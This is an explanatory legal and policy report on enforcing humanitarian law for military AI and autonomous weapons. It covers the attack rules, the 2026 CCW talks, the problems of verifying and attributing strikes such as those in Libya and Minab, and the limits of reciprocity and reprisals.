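# Can reciprocity and inspection enforce humanitarian law for military AI?

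## How humanitarian law applies to military AI and who enforces it

International humanitarian law (IHL), or the laws of war, is the part of international law that limits how states and armed groups fight. Its core is the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has joined, and Additional Protocol I of 1977, which holds the modern rules on attacks and has more than 170 parties. The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye have not joined the Protocol, but most of its basic rules on attacks bind them anyway as custom, meaning law that comes from what states consistently do and accept as binding. These rules apply whatever technology is used, so they already cover military AI, meaning the AI that armed forces use, above all to choose and attack targets.

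No police force enforces these rules. States that follow them do so because they expect an enemy to show restraint in return, because they care what other governments think of them, because their own armies punish breaches or, for a few kinds of weapon, because foreign inspectors check. All of these are enforcement in the broad sense of anything that makes breaking a rule worse for a state than keeping it. Reciprocity and inspection both depend on someone on the other side finding out what happened. That is harder with military AI, because the difference between a lawful attack and an unlawful one may lie in software that neither an enemy nor an inspector can see.

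### The rules on attack

The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions govern almost every attack, and a hypothetical strike can illustrate all three. An army uses a program that combines drone video, phone intercepts and satellite images to rank the buildings in a district by how likely each is to house a workshop for military drones. A joinery on the edge of a town ranks near the top. An officer studies the entry for a few minutes and approves it, and an aircraft bombs the building.

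Distinction requires an attacker to aim only at fighters and military objectives. A joinery is a civilian object, and it becomes a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The officer needs to know whether this particular building meets that test, but the program supplies only a score. Suppose the program catches 90% of military workshops and wrongly flags only 5% of ordinary buildings. In a hypothetical district of 10,000 buildings with 100 such workshops, it flags 90 workshops and 495 ordinary buildings, so about 85% of the list is wrong. When real targets are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct identifications even if the false-alarm rate is low, so an officer who bombs straight from such a list is not distinguishing between military objectives and civilian objects.

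If the joinery does build drones but four families live next door, an attack on it must still be proportionate. The Protocol forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Software can estimate how many people are inside the blast radius, but the law contains no formula for weighing those people against a month's output of drones, so software cannot supply one. Proportionality is judged by what a reasonable commander would have expected with the information available at the time, so a strike can be lawful even if it kills a dozen civilians, and unlawful even if by luck it kills nobody.

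The rule of precautions requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, warn them where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if new information shows it would be unlawful. At the joinery, that might mean another drone pass, a smaller bomb, or a strike at an hour when the families are out. What is feasible for the officer depends a good deal on how the army organizes the work, because someone with ninety entries to approve before the end of a shift will check each one less thoroughly than someone with three.

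The program in this example is a decision-support system, which proposes or ranks targets while a person formally decides. Suppose the army instead launches a drone that circles over the district, compares its camera images with a stored target profile, and dives on a match by itself. That drone is an autonomous weapon system, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The same three rules apply, but the people bound by them must make their judgments before launch, when they can only predict where and when the drone will attack.

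The border between the two is not always clear. In September 2026 an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the forum where states discuss autonomous weapons, agreed on a working definition of them. Aurel Sari explains in EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that it covers any combination of weapons and technological components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by a human operating the system. Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated". Sari worries that the looser wording fits a modern network, where one sensor finds a target, another confirms it and whichever weapon is closest fires. The parts that make up "the weapon" can then change from one attack to the next.

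According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, the group's chair recorded that whether a system meets the definition depends on what it can do, not on the purpose for which it was designed. The chair also distinguished two ways of instructing a weapon. A system seems to fall outside the definition if personnel pick out a particular formation, because they have then chosen a specific group of targets. It falls inside if they load a category, such as tanks, and leave the system to find its own examples.

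Decision-support software falls outside the definition as long as a person intervenes, however little thought that person gives. An officer who approves each entry in four seconds has intervened, but may not have exercised human control in the sense of a real decision by an accountable person rather than formal approval of a machine's choice.

### Rules of conduct and weapons bans

Distinction, proportionality and precautions are rules of conduct that govern how an army uses weapons it may lawfully own, while a weapons ban governs which weapons it may own. People often confuse the two when they discuss regulating military AI. The difference matters here because compliance with each leaves different evidence.

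Merely storing a shell full of nerve agent breaches the ban on chemical weapons, whatever its owner intends, so inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty can in principle establish a breach by finding the shell. An ordinary bomb, however, may be lawful in one attack and unlawful in another. To judge its use, an investigator has to learn what the commander knew, what harm the staff expected and what alternatives they had, and most of that information is in the attacker's own files. Counting an army's drones would not show how carefully it verifies targets, and even a thorough reconstruction of one strike would reveal little about the army's other weapons.

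Autonomous weapons don't fit neatly into either category. Enforcing a ban on them would require evidence that a forbidden capability exists, but that capability may be software on a drone that looks the same without it. Most of what governments have said they want from such weapons, such as human judgement and limits on area and duration, concerns how the weapons are used.

### Who enforces the rules now

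States mostly police their own compliance with humanitarian law, starting before a weapon enters service. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party, when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party but has conducted similar reviews as a matter of policy since 1974. The Protocol does not prescribe a review procedure or require states to publish the results or show them to outsiders. Only a minority of parties have said publicly that they have a standing review process.

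A few American legal opinions have become public, including ones on sniper ammunition and a combat shotgun. Those objects stay the same after the legal review, whereas a software update can change what an AI weapon attacks. The reviewer must also decide what to review. Sari points out on EJIL:Talk! that, read literally, the new definition might require separate Article 36 reviews for sensors and analysis software that are merely capable of supplying data to an autonomous weapon, and that it is unclear whether states intended this.

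During a war, humanitarian law is enforced day to day mostly through military discipline. Commanders must prevent, stop and report breaches, and armies investigate their own strikes. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military's investigation found that the aircraft's targeting system had directed the crew to an empty field, and that the crew then picked a nearby building that matched the description of their real target. Sixteen service members received administrative penalties, such as reprimands and removal from command. None faced criminal charges, because the investigators judged that nobody had meant to hit a hospital. After a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children, the Pentagon punished no one. In both cases, outsiders learned as much as they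 did about the decision because the attacking state chose to release information.

Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, a disproportionate attack is a war crime only if the attacker launched it intentionally, knowing that the harm to civilians would be clearly excessive. An officer who trusted a bad recommendation from an AI system will rarely meet that standard. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is also liable for crimes by subordinates that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. This could apply to a general who lets troops keep striking from the system's target list after repeated reports of civilian deaths, but only if a subordinate committed a crime. If everyone under the general's command relied on the software in good faith, there may be no crime for the general to answer for. Critics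 of autonomous weapons call this the accountability gap.

Proving unlawful targeting is hard even without software. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina in 2011, partly because it reasoned that shells landing more than 200 metres from any military target showed an unlawful attack on towns. In 2012 the appeals judges rejected the 200-metre standard as baseless and acquitted him by three votes to two. The prosecutors had evidence of where the shells landed, but they needed evidence of what the attackers had planned to hit. The International Criminal Court also has limited reach. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have not joined it. In 2024 it issued warrants for senior Russian commanders over strikes on Ukraine's power grid, but they were in Russia.

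States are also responsible for what their forces do, whether or not any individual is guilty, and they owe compensation for violations. State responsibility seems better suited to errors that nobody intended. But claims are slow, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. The Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda there in 1999, won in 2005 and was awarded 325 million dollars in 2022, which Uganda began to pay that year.

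More often, states settle without admitting liability. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The United States settled in this way in 1996, paying the families $61.8 million. Investigators could establish that this was an early case of people misreading a decision-support system because the ship had kept the data and the navy released its findings. A state that gets neither a judgment nor a settlement has few lawful ways to retaliate, since the law allows reprisals only within narrow limits.

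The Geneva Conventions do give outsiders a role. Each side in a war may appoint a protecting power, a neutral state that looks after its interests and visits its prisoners on enemy territory. Both sides have to agree on the appointment, which has happened in only about five conflicts since 1949, most recently the Falklands War of 1982. Protecting powers have always worked mainly with people in enemy hands, and they have no role in checking how an army picks its targets.

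The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission comes closer to what enforcing the law on military AI would require. Additional Protocol I created it as a standing body of fifteen experts to inquire into serious violations, and it has existed since 1991. It can investigate between states without special consent only if both have accepted its competence. Fewer than half the Protocol's parties have, and Russia withdrew its acceptance in 2019. The Commission may publish its findings only if all parties to the conflict ask it to. Its first investigation came in 2017, after an explosion in eastern Ukraine killed a paramedic on a monitoring patrol of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. That organisation requested the investigation; neither warring side did. The Commission's team concluded that a mine had caused the blast and that the patrol had probably not been its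 target. The case shows that the Commission can do competent forensic work when it is given access. But investigating an AI targeting recommendation would require records from the attacker's own servers, not just fragments from the scene.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for more than ten years without agreeing on a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, describes the CCW as a 1980 framework convention with five protocols, each covering a category of weapon. The protocols mostly restrict the use of weapons, not their possession, and none of them sets up an inspectorate. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

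On 21 November 2026, the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. The legal news site Jurist reports that states will wait until the end of the drafting to decide whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

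Many governments had wanted more, including Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, which had proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027 on a new protocol. The Peruvian ambassador who chaired the committee then suggested a draft protocol by 2028, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

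Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still contained a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had gone. Løvold favours a treaty, and the details come from delegates because the room was closed to the press, but the result is not in dispute. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, also describes a softened agreement with no commitment to binding rules, though the UN's disarmament chief called it a "significant achievement".

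At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia argued that existing humanitarian law applies in full to weapons that use AI, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* transcript. Its delegate saw no convincing reason for extra prohibitions, said the weapons may even reduce harm to civilians, and argued that each state should decide for itself how humans control them. The United States has preferred voluntary norms, and Türkiye does not want the talks to lead to a binding instrument.

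The position that existing law is sufficient has some merit. The law already prohibits weapons that cannot be aimed at a military objective and attacks whose effects cannot be limited. If autonomous weapons turn out to be more accurate than frightened soldiers, a broad ban would lead to more civilian deaths. The position is weaker on the record of enforcement, because the fact that the law applies does not help anyone outside the attacking state find out whether that state complied.

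Those who want a treaty reply that general standards leave too much open. Austria warned at the same meeting of many national interpretations. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special mandate under the Geneva Conventions, makes the most specific case in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence of a person, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not seriously endanger civilians and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It would limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a day. The bus is a lawful target during the trip, but if it returns to civilian service before the weapon strikes,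 the weapon hits civilians.

Both proposals would also make violations easier to judge, because investigators would have something definite to look for. Investigators need the commander's reasoning to decide whether expected harm was "excessive", but they would examine the weapon to decide whether its target profile represents human beings. An army could still change the profile in software, so the gain may be smaller than it looks.

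Neither ICRC proposal provides for inspectors, and neither do the drafts from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS). The group worked from a "rolling text", which its chair revised after each round of talks. The version of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (2025), has no verification clause. Its closest provisions leave oversight to each state. They encourage states to exchange practices on legal reviews voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. They also have states review any change to a weapon that significantly affects how it finds and attacks targets, and maintain "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents.

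That version did contain a rule on possession, which inspectors could have checked. States were not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, except for a minimum number for training and countermeasures, which they would later destroy.

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists one more rolling text, of 5 June 2026, followed by two drafts of the group's final report. The second draft, of 3 September, no longer had the paragraph on manufacturing. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript, the chair explains that some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounds like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil said they regretted the paragraph's removal.

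In the last two days, the text also lost its references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), which blames Russia and the United States, among others. Traceability, the ability to reconstruct afterwards how a system arrived at a target, probably matters most for enforcement, because requiring it would have obliged armies to keep records that an investigator could ask for.

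The final report seems to contain no verification clause either. The chair's summary of it for the United Nations preparatory meeting covered the definition, the application of humanitarian law, human control and judgement, measures to reduce risk, and accountability, but not verification. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye said before the adoption that nobody should read the report as requiring "the sharing of proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets". The chair asked whether anyone else wished to speak on the issue, and no one did.

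## What outsiders can and cannot observe about military AI

If governments will not share source code, an enemy, a journalist or a UN investigator has to judge an army's use of AI from other evidence. Sceptics argue that the other evidence can never be enough:

1. Breaking a rule costs a state something only if others detect the violation, work out who committed it and can tell it apart from an accident.
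2. With military AI, the facts that settle those matters lie in software and in the mind of the person operating it.
3. Outsiders can observe neither.
4. So outsiders cannot enforce humanitarian law for military AI.

Enforcement requires outsiders to detect some violations, but not all of them. Suppose a violation brings a military gain G, exposure brings the state a loss C, and outsiders expose a share p of all violations. A state that weighs only gains and losses will comply when p × C is greater than G. If the loss from exposure is ten times the gain from the violation, outsiders can miss most violations and still deter the state, as long as they expose more than one in ten.

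Ruling out an accident matters more for some enforcement mechanisms than for others. A claim for compensation against a state may succeed without proof of intent. Mutual restraint is more fragile, because a false alarm can lead a state to retaliate against an enemy that was keeping the rules.

Governments also make rules without an agreed way to check compliance. Wan, Tefera and colleagues reviewed 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* and found that nearly 40% had no oversight of any kind. This shows that states thought those agreements worth signing without inspectors, but not that they obeyed them.

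The rest of the argument depends on which question an outsider is trying to answer: whether a weapon can attack on its own, whether its operators had switched that mode on, what part software played in a particular strike, or whether the strike was lawful. The answers are largely independent. A drone can have an autonomous mode that nobody uses, an autonomous attack on a tank can be lawful, and a strike that officers planned on paper maps can be a war crime.

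### Capability and settings

A weapon's appearance is poor evidence of whether it can attack on its own. Kallenborn (2025) points out in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that an autonomous weapon may look the same as a remotely operated one, and that lethal autonomy is sometimes "just a setting".

Two identical drones might each carry a camera, a radio, an image-processing chip and a small warhead, and run the same program. The program finds vehicles in the camera image and scores each one by comparing it with stored examples. On one drone, the program sends the picture to an operator and waits for the operator to choose a vehicle. On the other, someone has changed a setting so that the program doesn't wait, and the drone dives at the vehicle with the highest score.

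Armies have ordinary reasons to install nearly all of this equipment. Jamming often cuts the radio link near the end of a drone's flight, so manufacturers add machine vision that keeps the drone on a target the operator has already chosen. Under a ban on autonomous weapons, an inspector who found the camera, chip and vision software would still not know whether the drone was permitted.

Inspectors could check which software a drone carried only at the time of the inspection. They could copy the software and compute a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the code. If the hash matches that of a version that lawyers have approved, the drone had approved software on it when the inspectors made the copy. An hour later, a technician could install another version in minutes, without a factory and without changing the outside of the drone. The owner could also remove the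 autonomous mode the night before a visit and restore it the day after. Rebuilding a scrapped missile force would take much longer, and foreign satellites would probably photograph some of the work.

Outsiders can learn about capability in other ways. Satellite images can show drone factories and test ranges, but not what a drone does with its camera images. Intelligence services have a better chance of finding this out, because an army that plans to use an autonomous mode has to test it, write it into doctrine and train people on it. That work produces documents and conversations that someone may intercept or leak. Manufacturers sometimes reveal the capability themselves because they want customers to know what their products can do.

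Outsiders can also learn from battlefield wreckage. Kallenborn argues that a drone with no means of receiving commands very probably operated autonomously, and that the absence of a specialised AI chip is strong evidence that a drone could not operate autonomously. The second inference seems too strong, because Israel's Harpy, which finds and attacks radars by homing in on their signals, was in service well before such chips existed.

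It is harder to establish whether someone had switched on the autonomous mode, because the strike leaves the same damage either way. Soldiers under attack can see a drone dive, but not whether a person several kilometres away chose them as the target. Kallenborn suggests looking for drones that react faster than any human could, or for hundreds of drones changing course together as events unfold, which would be too much for individual pilots. But drones that follow GPS routes programmed in advance can look similar.

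Intelligence services can also listen for the radio link between a drone and its operator. If a drone kept chasing a moving truck after jamming had cut the link, software was steering it, but the operator might have picked out the truck beforehand. To learn whether the operator or the software chose the target, investigators would usually need the drone's logs or an account from someone on the launching side.

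### The Kargu-2 drone in Libya

The difference between having an autonomous mode and using it explains much of a dispute over the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, that has lasted more than five years. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya described how the Tripoli government's forces had driven back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020. The panel said that armed drones or autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating troops, and that the autonomous weapons were programmed to be able to attack without a data link to an operator. Ismail Demir, then Türkiye's head of defence industries, denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 in this way, but Kallenborn notes that he acknowledged Turkish platforms could field the technology.

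The two sides largely agree on what the weapon could do, since the panel's remark about programming concerns its capability, which Demir more or less conceded. What the operators did in any given attack remains unresolved. The panel mentioned autonomous weapons alongside ordinary armed drones, and "remotely engaged" would describe a piloted drone just as well. It published no flight log, intercepted signal or operator's account from an identified autonomous attack. Demir's denial is also weak evidence, since a Turkish official would probably have issued it whatever had happened. Human Rights Watch campaigns against such weapons and would have good reason to cite a confirmed case, but its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) still qualifies its mention of the Kargu-2 in Libya with the word "reportedly".

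Even if the attack had been confirmed as autonomous, that alone would not have made it unlawful. Retreating soldiers remain lawful targets unless they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and the trucks in a military convoy are military objectives. An investigator would need to know whether any of the soldiers had been trying to surrender. Under the ICRC's proposed ban on using autonomous weapons against people, attacking those soldiers in autonomous mode would be a violation in itself. But to apply the ban, investigators would have to establish that the weapon was in autonomous mode, which outsiders failed to do in Libya.

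### Hidden facts in older law

Much of humanitarian law depended on hidden facts long before AI, and courts have sometimes enforced it anyway. Deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime, and whether an attack was deliberate depends on what somebody was thinking. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia nevertheless convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić in 2003 over the sniping and shelling of Sarajevo. The judges looked at how far away the shooters had been, what the victims were wearing and doing, whether there was fighting nearby, and how often such shootings happened. Together, these facts made it implausible that the shootings were accidental.

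UN investigators still reason this way. In March 2026 a fact-finding mission on Iran reported on an Israeli air strike that killed more than 70 people at Tehran's Evin prison in June 2025. According to Arab News' *UN report says Israeli airstrike on Iran prison is a war crime*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that Israel had intentionally attacked a civilian object. To Vima reports that the mission worked from witness testimony, satellite images and other documents. But "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court applies, and appeals judges can reject such inferences, as they did in the Gotovina case.

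Software is in some ways easier to investigate than a mind. It can record what it displayed and when, and an investigator with a copy can rerun it on the same data, which nobody can do with a general's reasoning. But the attacker holds the copy, and access to it might not be enough. Human Rights Watch describes systems that leave no readable trace of their reasoning, systems whose users do not know what data went in, and outputs that depend on how sensors, classifiers and displays interact. Even an honest operator cannot explain afterwards why the software proposed a building as a target if they never understood the reason.

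AI also makes patterns of attacks harder to interpret. If snipers shoot people fetching water month after month, it is hard to believe the shootings are accidents. But if an army's software mistakes water tankers for fuel trucks, every drone that runs it will make the same mistake, and the people being attacked will see what looks like a policy of destroying their water supply, even though the army did not at first intend this. If the army keeps using the software after receiving reports of the error, it can no longer call further strikes on water tankers accidents.

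Software's role in a particular strike is probably the hardest thing for outsiders to discover. A missile flies to the same coordinates whether a clerk or a program supplied them, so satellite images and witnesses provide almost no evidence of which it was. Intercepted messages might provide some, but in practice most of the evidence comes from leaks. Satellite images and witnesses are more useful for judging whether the strike was lawful, because they can establish who was in the targeted building and what an attacker could have noticed beforehand.

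### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air war against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, most of them children. The Associated Press article *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that there has been no final count.

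Outsiders took less than two weeks to work out who was responsible for the strike on the school in Minab, Iran. Satellite images from 4 March showed a tight pattern of damage that experts thought was consistent with a targeted air strike, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On 8 March an Iranian news agency released video of a missile hitting the naval base next to the school. Open-source investigators at Bellingcat identified the missile as an American Tomahawk, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). Three days later, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cited two US officials who said the military had preliminarily found that an American attack was responsible.

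Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told a congressional committee in May that the school strike had "correlated" with an American one, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site*. The Associated Press (2026) reported that President Trump was still saying "I don't think it was us" that summer.

Outsiders were able to detect and attribute this strike, but the conditions were favourable. The missile was distinctive, commercial satellites photographed the damage, and American officials talked to reporters. A cheap drone built from commercial parts would have left investigators much less evidence, and officials in Russia or China leak far less often.

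Outsiders also know about the targeting process mostly from leaks. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, which relies on CNN's sources, reports that Central Command built the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information. In July, 25 senators listed further reported failures in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). An analyst had reportedly noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, but had recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the database planners used to develop targets. CNN's sources also said, in a report carried by KEYT, that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about out-of-date intelligence for "expediency". The senators acknowledged that they were repeating press reports, so their letter is not independent confirmation. As of September, the Pentagon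 had not released its investigation.

None of this settles what part AI played. The obvious candidate is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that processes satellite and surveillance data and highlights possible targets for analysts. American forces used it in the campaign. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, writes that it helped identify targets in Iran, and Human Rights Watch adds that it reportedly worked with Anthropic's Claude language model to pick out priority targets and help select munitions.

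It is much less clear whether Maven played any part in the strike on this school. When asked in March whether AI had played a role, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office referred the question to Central Command, which declined to comment (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Legal scholar Natali Gbele's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, April 2026) discusses what went wrong "if" Maven was in use. The only connection it reports is indirect, in that officers should have rechecked the old record against images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which uses Maven. Press reports cited by Gbele say an internal inquiry blamed human error, not technology.

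Others omit the "if". Wan and colleagues write that Maven "had processed stale data" about the school, and credit an investigation by Military Times. Military Times did cover the subject in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), but the article's summary cites a Ukrainian drone developer, who said the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The developer could recognise a type of danger, but probably had no way of knowing what was on Central Command's screens.

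The inference has some basis. By September, more than 100,000 personnel were using Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). It had also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). The record of the school may well have passed through it at some point. But because so many people use Maven for so many purposes, its general use is weak evidence about any one strike.

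The leaks suggest that the cause was more likely an old record than new software. In a letter, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) asks why the school stayed on the target list for years after American intelligence had warned about it. If it was on the list for years, nobody needed AI to nominate it in February. According to Harici, a Turkish outlet retelling CNN's report, the warnings that commanders bypassed were automated, and a senior officer had to approve every target. On that account, people overrode the software when it flagged the problem, rather than trusting it too much.

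Gbele thinks the distinction between human error and software is too sharp, because a system built for speed can keep passing along an outdated label until analysts mistake it for a verified one. This is also plausible, since American and Israeli forces reportedly struck nearly 2,000 targets in the first four days, or about one every three minutes. A record of what the approving officer saw could show which account is right, if the Pentagon kept one and released it.

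Investigators could judge whether the strike was lawful without settling any of this. The duty to verify a target depends on what the attacker could feasibly have checked, and outsiders could look at much the same satellite images as the attacker. In July, six UN experts wrote to Washington that the school's murals and playing fields were reportedly visible on such images and that it had its own walls and entrance, in a letter published by the UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2026).

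In September the UN fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the building was the intended point of impact and had not been hit by a stray missile. The Associated Press reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. *UN Report* (Anzalone 2026), published by the campaigning site Antiwar.com, quotes the mission's finding that the United States acted "with the requisite mental element of recklessness".

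The mission had therefore inferred a state of mind from the outside, much as the judges did in the Galić case, where they also counted recklessness as wilful. The International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge, so a court applying it might disagree. The mission also relied partly on civil society organisations for its account of the intelligence failure, and the White House and the State Department rejected its report.

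Minab was an easier case than most, because a working school with no military use is not a lawful target under any interpretation of the law. The sceptics' argument is stronger on proportionality, because outsiders can count the dead but cannot know how many deaths the planners expected.

Outsiders can compare many strikes when a single strike reveals too little. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined American strikes in Somalia around the time the military introduced AI into its targeting there. It found that civilian harm rose, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. Such a comparison requires no access to the software, but other things changed in the same years. For example, the United States loosened its rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in 2017, which could have increased civilian deaths with or without AI. The figures are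 a good reason to doubt promises that AI makes strikes safer for civilians, but they cannot show that the software caused the increase.

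## What the law allows a state to do when its enemy breaks the rules

If a government has good evidence that its enemy is violating humanitarian law, whether it may stop complying depends on what "reciprocity" means. Lawyers and philosophers use the word for at least four different ideas.

The rule against killing prisoners illustrates four meanings of reciprocity. Reciprocity can be a condition of being bound, so that a state owes the rule only to enemies that have accepted it. It can be a licence to retaliate, so that a state that has accepted the rule may still kill prisoners to make an enemy stop doing the same. It can be an expectation of fair return, where a state spares prisoners partly because it hopes that others will spare its soldiers. And it can be mutual recognition between persons, where captor and captive each accept that they would owe the other the same treatment if their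 positions were swapped. Modern humanitarian law has almost abolished reciprocity as a condition and has left very little of the licence to retaliate, but governments and soldiers still expect fair return.

### From a bargain to an unconditional duty

The Fourth Hague Convention of 1907, which contained the main rules on land warfare, made those rules conditional on reciprocity. Under Article 2, they applied only between states that had joined, and only if every state fighting in the war had joined. One small country that fought without having joined could therefore release all the great powers from the treaty. Serbia had this effect in 1914 because it had not ratified the convention, although the older Hague rules of 1899 still applied then.

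The 1929 Geneva Convention on prisoners of war dropped the all-parties clause, so its members stayed bound to one another even if a non-member entered the war. But they owed nothing under the treaty to a state outside it. The Soviet Union had not joined, and German officials used this as one of their excuses for the treatment of Soviet prisoners, about three million of whom died.

Common Article 1, which opens all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, commits states to respect the Convention and ensure respect for it "in all circumstances". According to an article from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy at West Point, Jean Pictet's 1960 commentary interpreted this to mean that one party's duties do not depend on another's compliance. Article 2 retains some reciprocity by requiring a state outside the Conventions to accept and apply them in order to benefit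 from them, but this stopped mattering once every state had joined.

Ordinary treaties still work on reciprocity. Under Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), if one party to a two-state fishing agreement violates a provision essential to its purpose, the other may suspend or end the agreement. If the treaty has many parties, a state that the breach specially affects may suspend it between itself and the violator. Article 60(5) exempts provisions "relating to the protection of the human person" in humanitarian treaties, especially bans on reprisals. The exception makes sense because a rule against shooting prisoners protects people who usually have no say in how their own army behaves, while fishing quotas benefit the states that trade them. The exception doesn't cover every provision of every treaty about war, so whether it covers weapons bans is open to argument.

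### Reprisals

A belligerent reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act in war that a state commits to make its enemy stop violating the law. In July 1863, after Confederate forces had murdered and enslaved captured Black soldiers, Abraham Lincoln ordered that one Confederate prisoner be executed for every Union soldier killed in violation of the laws of war, and that one be put to hard labour for every Union soldier enslaved. The law of the time tolerated such orders, but it now forbids all reprisals against prisoners.

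The reprisals that remain have to meet strict conditions. Moir, in *Reappraising Reprisals against Enemy Civilians in Customary International Humanitarian Law*, lists seven:

1. The enemy has already acted unlawfully.
2. The purpose is to restore compliance with the law, not to take revenge.
3. The state gives reasonable notice and says publicly that the act is a reprisal.
4. It has exhausted other ways of securing compliance.
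5. The reprisal is proportionate to the original violation.
6. The government authorises it, not a commander in the field.
7. It ends once the enemy complies.

Unlike the rule for ordinary attacks, proportionality here compares the reprisal with the enemy's violation.

Germany failed several of these conditions at once in a dispute over Naulilaa, a Portuguese post in Angola. In October 1914 Portuguese soldiers there shot dead three members of a German party after a misunderstanding, and German forces responded with six attacks on Portuguese territory. In 1928 arbitrators held that these attacks were not lawful reprisals, because Germany had no sufficient cause, had made no prior demand and had responded out of all proportion. Portugal was neutral in 1914, so this was not strictly a wartime reprisal, but in war too a government can mistake an accident for a crime and retaliate before anyone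 has checked.

Treaties have also steadily reduced the list of people and things a state may choose as targets of a reprisal.

| Treaty | Reprisals it forbids |
|---|---|
| Geneva Convention of 1929 | Against prisoners of war |
| Geneva Conventions of 1949 | Against prisoners; wounded, sick and shipwrecked people; medical staff, buildings and equipment; and civilians in enemy hands, for example under occupation |
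| Hague Convention of 1954 | Against cultural property |
| Additional Protocol I of 1977 | Against all civilians and civilian objects, food and water supplies, the natural environment, and dams, dykes and nuclear power stations |
| CCW protocol on mines, as amended in 1996 | Against civilians or civilian objects, by means of mines or booby-traps |

A state that has joined all of these treaties without reservations can direct reprisals only at enemy forces and other military objectives, which it may attack anyway. Moir concludes that a lawful reprisal then has to use either a lawful weapon in an otherwise unlawful way or an otherwise unlawful weapon. The state still may not use weapons that a treaty bans under any circumstances, such as chemical weapons.

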